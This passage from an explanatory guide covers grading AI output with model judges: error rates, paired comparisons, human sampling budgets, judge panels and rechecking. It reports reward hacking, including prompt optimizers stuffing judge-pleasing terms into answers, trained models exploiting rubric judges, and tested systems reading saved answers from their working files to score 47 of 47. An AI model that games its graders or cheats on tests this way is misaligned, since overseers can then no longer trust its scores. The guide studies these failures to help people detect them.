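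Crayton looked for such gaps in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received different follow-up prompts. A scorer that combined fixed rules with a model judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers it looked accurate, with an F1 score of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the sound answers under one prompt and 33.3% under another, although the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

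The clearer evidence comes from 300 combinations of model and question that the scorer graded under several prompts. Telling a model that it surely knew the answer seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. When a separate model regraded the same answers, the rise was only 2.3 points, and the true effect could have been zero. Two other comparisons kept the same direction after regrading. Because both graders were language models, the study shows that the choice of grader can change a conclusion, but not which grader was right.

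Crayton also tried measuring the scorer's errors separately for each prompt, with 48 labelled answers per prompt, and correcting the rates. The correction reduced an apparent difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −15 to +20. Grading both versions' answers to the same cases is a better use of labels. Suppose people grade both answers to 200 of the shop's 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and find 23 repairs and 29 breaks. That loss of 3 points, with a margin of ±7, rules out the judged gain of 8 but doesn't prove that the new version is worse. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference can narrow the margin by combining these human differences with the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 questions.

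### Tuning against one judge

The engineer will probably try many drafts, keeping each edit that raises the judged score, and software can now do this automatically. The final score will then be too high, partly because of luck. If she tries 20 equally good drafts on 50 cases, and any two drafts get different results on 26% of the cases, the best will seem, on average, nine or ten points better than a typical draft. Testing it on new cases removes that advantage.

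The other reason is that an edit can raise the score by making bad answers look good to the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Fresh cases don't reveal this if the same judge grades them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically tunes prompts for reviewing contracts. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain terms, so the system added a stock introduction full of them to every explanation. The judged pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at finding faulty clauses did not improve.

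Experiments on model training show how the scores separate over time. Training changes the model itself rather than its prompt, and usually optimizes much harder for the judge's score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics. The answers were then regraded by three stronger models that were not used in the training, and whose grades agreed with human experts about as well as people agree with one another. These models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

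In a similar experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training judge's score climbed to 72% while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A consistently stricter second judge could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause by deliberately adding known faults to a judge. Training with the ordinary judge raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge also gave a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1. But in two of the eight combinations of fault and task, the model never learned to exploit the fault, so a flawed judge doesn't always ruin the result.

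These experiments used models as the reference, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used people. A model repeatedly revised essays in response to a judge's feedback, and that judge came to score them much higher than human readers did. Scores for the same essays from a judge that took no part in the revisions stayed close to the human scores. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3.5.

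Tuning against a judge can still produce real gains. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for answering law exam questions with one judge and tested them on 2,541 other questions. Scores from the tuning judge rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points. A judge not used in the tuning also gave higher scores in all eight tests, by 1.0 to 12.1 points. Prompts tuned with the more lenient judge carried over better, perhaps because the stricter judge's feedback filled the prompts with rules about particular questions. Without human grades, though, the study can't rule out that the higher scores reflect faults both judges share.

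### Checks from outside the tuning

A reserved evaluation set guards against luck and overfitting. Wahi's system divides the cases once, tunes on one part, and reports only the pass rate on the other, so that individual failures in the reserved part can't influence the prompt. On the largest set, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 reserved ones. The gain on the reserved cases is only two more passes, which is weak evidence for Wahi's conclusion that the improvement was general. The shop should reserve a few hundred cases and use them only to test versions it might release.

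A second judge from another model family can show when tuning has started to exploit the first. The engineer should watch whether the second judge's score keeps rising and ignore how high it is. The second judge should also not rely on the same rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a much better judge, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions if they used the rubric. Asked to judge overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The shop's first rubric had the same weakness because it had no line about false promises.

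The last check is a blind comparison by people. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten students compared 20 pairs of outputs from two tuned prompts, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced which. On average, 87% of them preferred the output the judge had scored higher. The researchers picked only pairs with different judge scores, so the test checked the judge's preferences but couldn't show how often either prompt was better. The shop should instead choose its pairs at random from the reserved set. If people compare 100 pairs and call 40 ties, the new version has to win at least 39 of the other 60 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Since both answers in a pair may be wrong, the graders should also pass or fail each one.

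The engineer should read the tuned prompt too. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used software to tune prompts against deliberately flawed scoring. The measured score generally rose and the true score fell, but the prompts often described in plain words how to exploit the flaw. When another model deleted those passages, the true score recovered. In most of these runs the researchers had told the software to look for exploits, so accidental ones may be harder to spot. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects a whole class of later answers, and that even a small, readable change can have effects nobody expected.

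### The release decision

Before comparing the versions, the manager should decide how large a loss she could accept. She might release a new version only if the human grades rule out a loss of more than three points. With 200 pairs and a margin of ±7, people would have to find a gain of at least four. If the new version is also cheaper to run, she might accept a larger possible loss. The comparison then goes in order of cost:

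1. **Code checks.** Both versions answer the reserved questions, and code compares the results with the calendar and the refund records. If the new version sends out a refund on day 32, the release stops, whatever the judge's verdict. Wahi's system also lets a failed code check overrule a model's approval. In about 50 rounds of tuning, its fixed checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.
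2. **Judged difference.** The judge grades both versions' answers, and the engineer calculates the paired difference and its margin. If there is no gain, she can usually return to editing before taking up anyone else's time.
3. **Human sample.** People grade both answers to about 200 of the questions, chosen at random, without seeing the verdicts or knowing which version wrote which answer. If their result conflicts with the judge's, the manager goes by theirs.
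4. **Changed cases.** The manager reads every case that the new version broke in the human sample, and some that it repaired.

Including a test case that is impossible to pass honestly can help reveal cheating. In some of Wahi's early runs, the systems being tested found saved answers in their working files and scored 47 out of 47. One case was impossible because it contained a mistake, so the perfect score showed that they had cheated. When they had no access to those files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

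The manager has to read the cases whose results changed, because the pass rate counts every failure equally. In the first example, the nine answers that the new prompt fixed might have been missing only a date, while the four it broke might tell customers that a refund is on its way when it isn't. In that case, she should send the new prompt back, even if a larger test confirmed the 10-point gain.

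## Dividing the grading between judges and people

Once the new version is live, the shop's assistant might answer 10,000 refund questions a month. At two minutes each, grading all the answers would take the manager about 330 hours, so a judge has to grade most of them. Studies that compare judges with professionals can help her decide which judgments to leave to the judge.

### Where judges match professionals

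HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. A judge marks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against 34 of the criteria, one of which concerns sending emergency patients to a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

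The judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 when measured against the physicians' grades. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria that an answer met and one for criteria that it didn't. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes that OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. But a newer judge may not score much higher, because disagreement among the physicians limits the score. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same grades, and individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. The result also varies with the sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, also tested judges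 on 52 of the English cases, and there the best judge scored 0.674 and physicians scored 0.728.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on longer work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. A judge based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

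The gap is larger than it looks because the measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a judge that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Above that floor, the judge's agreement was about three quarters of the experts'. The judge did worse at grading OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because of self-preference. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the tasks, including some that required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so both figures would probably be lower for today's models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by experts.

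In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three models rated the support on 21 dimensions. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises small differences on a scale less than large ones. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

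| What the raters assessed | Two experts (median of three pairs) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Staying relevant to the conversation | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 dimensions | 0.58 | 0.60 |

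The last row doesn't prove that the judge is as good as an expert, because the median of three ratings is a steadier target than one expert's rating. But the judge clearly agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did (the crowdworkers' median kappa with the experts was 0.33). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better on the weak dimensions. The judge also tended to agree with the experts where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67), and that pattern will probably hold for newer models.

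### What makes a criterion easy

Agreement was high on dimensions that raters could see directly in the text, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice. It was lower where raters had to infer what someone meant or felt. For example, experts read "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, while one crowdworker read it as validating the person's emotions.

A judge can grade wrongly even when there is a visible trace to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports mistakes that newer judges made on explicit rules. One rule asked for repetitive software tests to be combined. GPT-5.4 identified some combined tests, missed others that were still separate, and passed the answer. Another rule required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A judge is therefore more likely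 to go wrong when it has to check every instance of something, or when a rule goes against common practice, as the shop's ban on store credit does.

Rating scales are harder for judges than yes-or-no checks. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with human raters on all seven sets of outputs graded mainly on scales. On the essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human raters. So when two judges give an explanation the same score, they may both be applying the scale in a way the manager would reject.

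Missing information makes grading harder for people too. In the HealthBench data, an ambiguous question or missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying more facts will reduce disagreement somewhat but won't eliminate it.

For the refund assistant, the work might divide like this:

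| Question about the answer | Usual grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the refund record match the 30-day rule? | Code | The database settles it |
| Does the answer give the reason and the date? | Judge | Both are visible in the text |
| Does it promise store credit? | Judge | The promise is visible, and the policy is in the prompt |
| Does it hint at an exception? | Judge, with frequent human checks | The judge missed 11 of 25 inserted hints |
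| Did the customer feel fairly treated? | Customers | Neither experts nor judges can observe it |
| Is something wrong that no rubric mentions? | The manager | A judge looks only for what its prompt describes |

Kumar and colleagues found that, on six of nine dimensions, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to those of the people who had received the support. They suspect that the crowdworkers and recipients were both simply generous. Even so, an expert's rating is evidently a poor substitute for asking the customer.

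### Choosing live answers for people to read

The manager needs a random sample of live answers to estimate the pass rate. She should also read some answers that are likely to be bad or would do serious harm if they were, such as those on which two judges disagree and those about expensive orders. Complaints can reveal failures that nobody expected, but Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, skews towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. It advises teams to sort through feedback constantly and read a sample of conversations every week.

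The manager can't estimate the pass rate from the answers she picks this way. Suppose 9,000 of the month's 10,000 answers are good. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the judge fails 900 good answers and 700 bad ones. If she reads only those 1,600, she will pass 56% of them, although the true pass rate is 90%. She also won't see the 300 bad answers that the judge passed.

The false rate can even fall when the assistant hasn't changed. If an engineer improves the judge so that it wrongly fails only 450 good answers, the manager will pass 39% of what she reads, and the assistant will seem to have become much worse.

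Weighting can restore the right proportions in a sample picked at random within each group, but not in a sample of complaints, because nobody knows how likely a customer with a bad answer is to complain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using automated grading as a screen alongside periodic human review. The review has to include some answers that passed the screen.

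### Rare failures and false alarms

Some failures are rare but serious enough to look for among all 10,000 answers. Suppose the assistant accuses the customer of lying in 1% of them, and a judge built to find such answers is right 95% of the time on good and bad answers alike:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
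| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged answers are bad. The manager would spend about 20 hours reading them, and anyone who counted every flagged answer as bad would estimate the failure rate at 5.9% instead of 1%.

Catching more bad answers would barely raise the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Even if it caught all 100, precision would rise only to 17%. To improve precision further, the judge has to wrongly flag fewer of the 9,900 good answers. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of them.

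A random sample doesn't solve the problem either, because two hundred answers would contain two bad ones on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

Judges also raise false alarms in other kinds of system. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge in a system that turns questions into database queries. In a set of 234 cases chosen for calibration, the judge had wrongly failed 148. By a rough keyword count, 58% of these errors came from "phantom constraints", which seem to be requirements the judge had added itself.

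### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

Millions of teachers and students use MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. Each of the company's 21 judges checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress, a factual error or an answer that breaks off. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed those analysts. In six months the judges flagged 140,000 outputs, and a second model couldn't confirm the problem in 94% of them.

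The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** For 16 of the 21 judges, the same model now grades an output up to three, four or five times, and the output fails only if every run fails it. Grading stops at the first pass, so most outputs still need only one run. Outputs with split verdicts go on a list with lower priority.
- **Different models.** The team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best on tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
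- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now reserve a failure for clear cases or for faults that dominate the answer. One judge used to fail an answer for three phrases of praise close together, even if the answer went on to correct the student's work. Now the praise has to be unmistakable, include at least five such phrases, and crowd out the teaching.

The team measured the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 2,482 synthetic test cases. The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

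To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team built a second set of 570 answers, each with an obvious, serious failure that a person had confirmed. Every judge caught all of its cases, though some had caught as few as 73% before. The team also rejected some candidate settings because of individual cases. One setting had passed an answer that helped a student with schoolwork but ignored the sentence "I can't take this anymore, everything is falling apart".

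The improvement is large, but the 49% needs qualification. The team used the same 2,482 cases to choose the settings and to report the result. It also checked the flags from before the changes partly by fixed rules, but checked those from after the changes entirely by hand. Thirty of the 43 real failures were malformed or truncated answers, which code can often detect. Of the 58 flags from the other 19 judges, only 13 (22%) were real.

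The second set shows only that the judges still catch blatant failures, because it contains no moderate ones, which softer rubrics are most likely to let through. Some judges had very few cases, and a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true catch rate of about 74%.

Rubric changes seem to have helped most. When the team kept the rubrics fixed and required three runs to agree, flags from three of the judges fell by about 40% on average. If the false alarms had been random, almost all would have disappeared. So most must have come from a judge misreading the same answer the same way each time, which only a better rubric or model can fix.

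Requiring repeated failures also means missing some real problems. If the refund judge fails a hint about an exception on 80% of runs, it will fail that hint five times in a row only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because a separate system moderates conversations as they happen, and they say the rule would be wrong for that system. The shop could use the rule to shorten the manager's reading list, but not to decide whether an answer is safe to send.

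Five other judges checked whether an answer followed all its instructions, but they never became precise enough to use. The team now plans to write a narrow judge for each of the most important instructions.

### Panels of judges

Some teams use a panel of different models instead of running one model several times. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 vote on whether answers to factual questions were correct. On one dataset, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, and the panel cost seven to eight times less.

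Much of that advantage came from GPT-4's prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, and Haiku alone reached 0.749. All these models are now obsolete, and later research has weakened the general case for panels.

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

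effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of pairs, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On a second dataset, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of pairs and the panel on 77.7%.

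Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company. Ambiguous pairs explain only part of this correlation. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and again found about two effective votes. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with weaker models that made different mistakes. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding the right replacements requires human labels.

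Passing doubtful answers to a stronger model has the same limitation. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96% of the general models' verdicts repeated the specialised judge Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Even with more expensive models as the second judge and the best possible threshold for passing answers on, accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge. If the first judge's verdict on an important answer is uncertain, the answer should therefore go to a person.

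A second judge is still useful for choosing which items human graders read. Kohli's panel was right on 63% of the pairs its judges disagreed about and 91% of the pairs they agreed on, so the manager will find more errors where judges disagree.

### When to recheck the judge

A judge that passed its checks in March may be wrong in June. The shop should recheck it after any of these changes:

| Change | Risk | Check |
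|---|---|---|
| New judge model | Scores move although the assistant hasn't changed | Run the new model on the saved labelled answers |
| New judge prompt | Fixing one error causes another | Do the same, and repeat the test with inserted errors |
| New model or prompt for the assistant | The assistant makes mistakes the judge hasn't seen | Have people label a sample of the new answers |
| New kind of customer or product | Questions differ from those in the labelled set | Label a random sample from that group |
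| New returns policy | Old labels and reference answers are wrong | Correct them before running anything |

Changing the model behind a judge can change its scores dramatically. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to spend time proving that its products hadn't changed.

Subtracting a constant won't correct the shift in scores caused by a change of judge, because the shift varies in size and direction across questions and criteria. *MeditronFO* compares the scores that two judges gave the same model on HealthBench. Gemma-4-31B scored it 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that many conversations share. Rankings may change less than scores. In *MedPsy* (2026), three judges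 gave clearly different scores but put the final models in the same order. An unexpected change of judge may therefore distort the monthly pass rate more than it distorts a comparison of two prompts graded by the same judge.

The first two checks in the table need few or no new labels, because the shop already has human labels for 100 good and 100 bad answers. It can also run the judge on 50 of these answers every week. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual variation between runs, the judge has changed, even if the supplier announced nothing.

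### A monthly budget for the refund assistant

Suppose the manager and the support lead can spare ten hours a month between them, which is enough for 300 labels at two minutes each. The assistant gives 10,000 answers, and about 90% of them are good.

| Answers | Labels | Bad answers to expect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random live answers | 150 | 15 | Estimating the pass rate and finding what the judge misses |
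| 30 of the same answers, graded by the second person | 30 | Already counted | Checking that both people apply the same standard |
| Random answers that the judge failed | 40 | 17 or 18 | Finding false alarms and improving the judge's prompt |
| Answers on which a second judge disagrees | 30 | Unknown | Finding errors by either judge |
| Complaints and reopened conversations | 30 | Unknown | Finding failures that the rubric leaves out |
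| Answers about the most expensive orders | 20 | Unknown | Catching costly mistakes |

Half of the labels go to the random sample. It gives a pass rate with a margin of about four points either way when combined with the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 answers. The judge will have passed four or five of the 15 bad answers in the sample. Fifteen bad answers are too few to measure specificity in one month, but after six months the shop will have about 90 recent ones. The second grades total 90 a quarter, enough for a rough check on whether the two people are starting to grade differently.

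Suppose human graders pass 135 of the 150 random answers and 50 of the 120 that the shop picked for other reasons. The manager should report 90%, the pass rate for the random answers, because only the random sample represents the service customers get. Pooling all 270 would give 69%, a figure that depends on which other answers the shop picked.

Grading all 10,000 answers on three criteria with GPT-5.6 Luna would add only about $11.

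The budget doesn't cover the comparison needed for a major release. Grading both versions' answers to 200 questions takes 400 labels, or more than 13 hours, so the shop can do it only a few times a year. It can save this comparison for a new model or a rewritten prompt, and rely on code and the judge for small edits. In a month when the manager has less time, she should first cut the answers about expensive orders and those the judges disagree on. If she cut the random sample instead, she could no longer estimate the pass rate or find the bad answers that both judges pass and no customer complains about.
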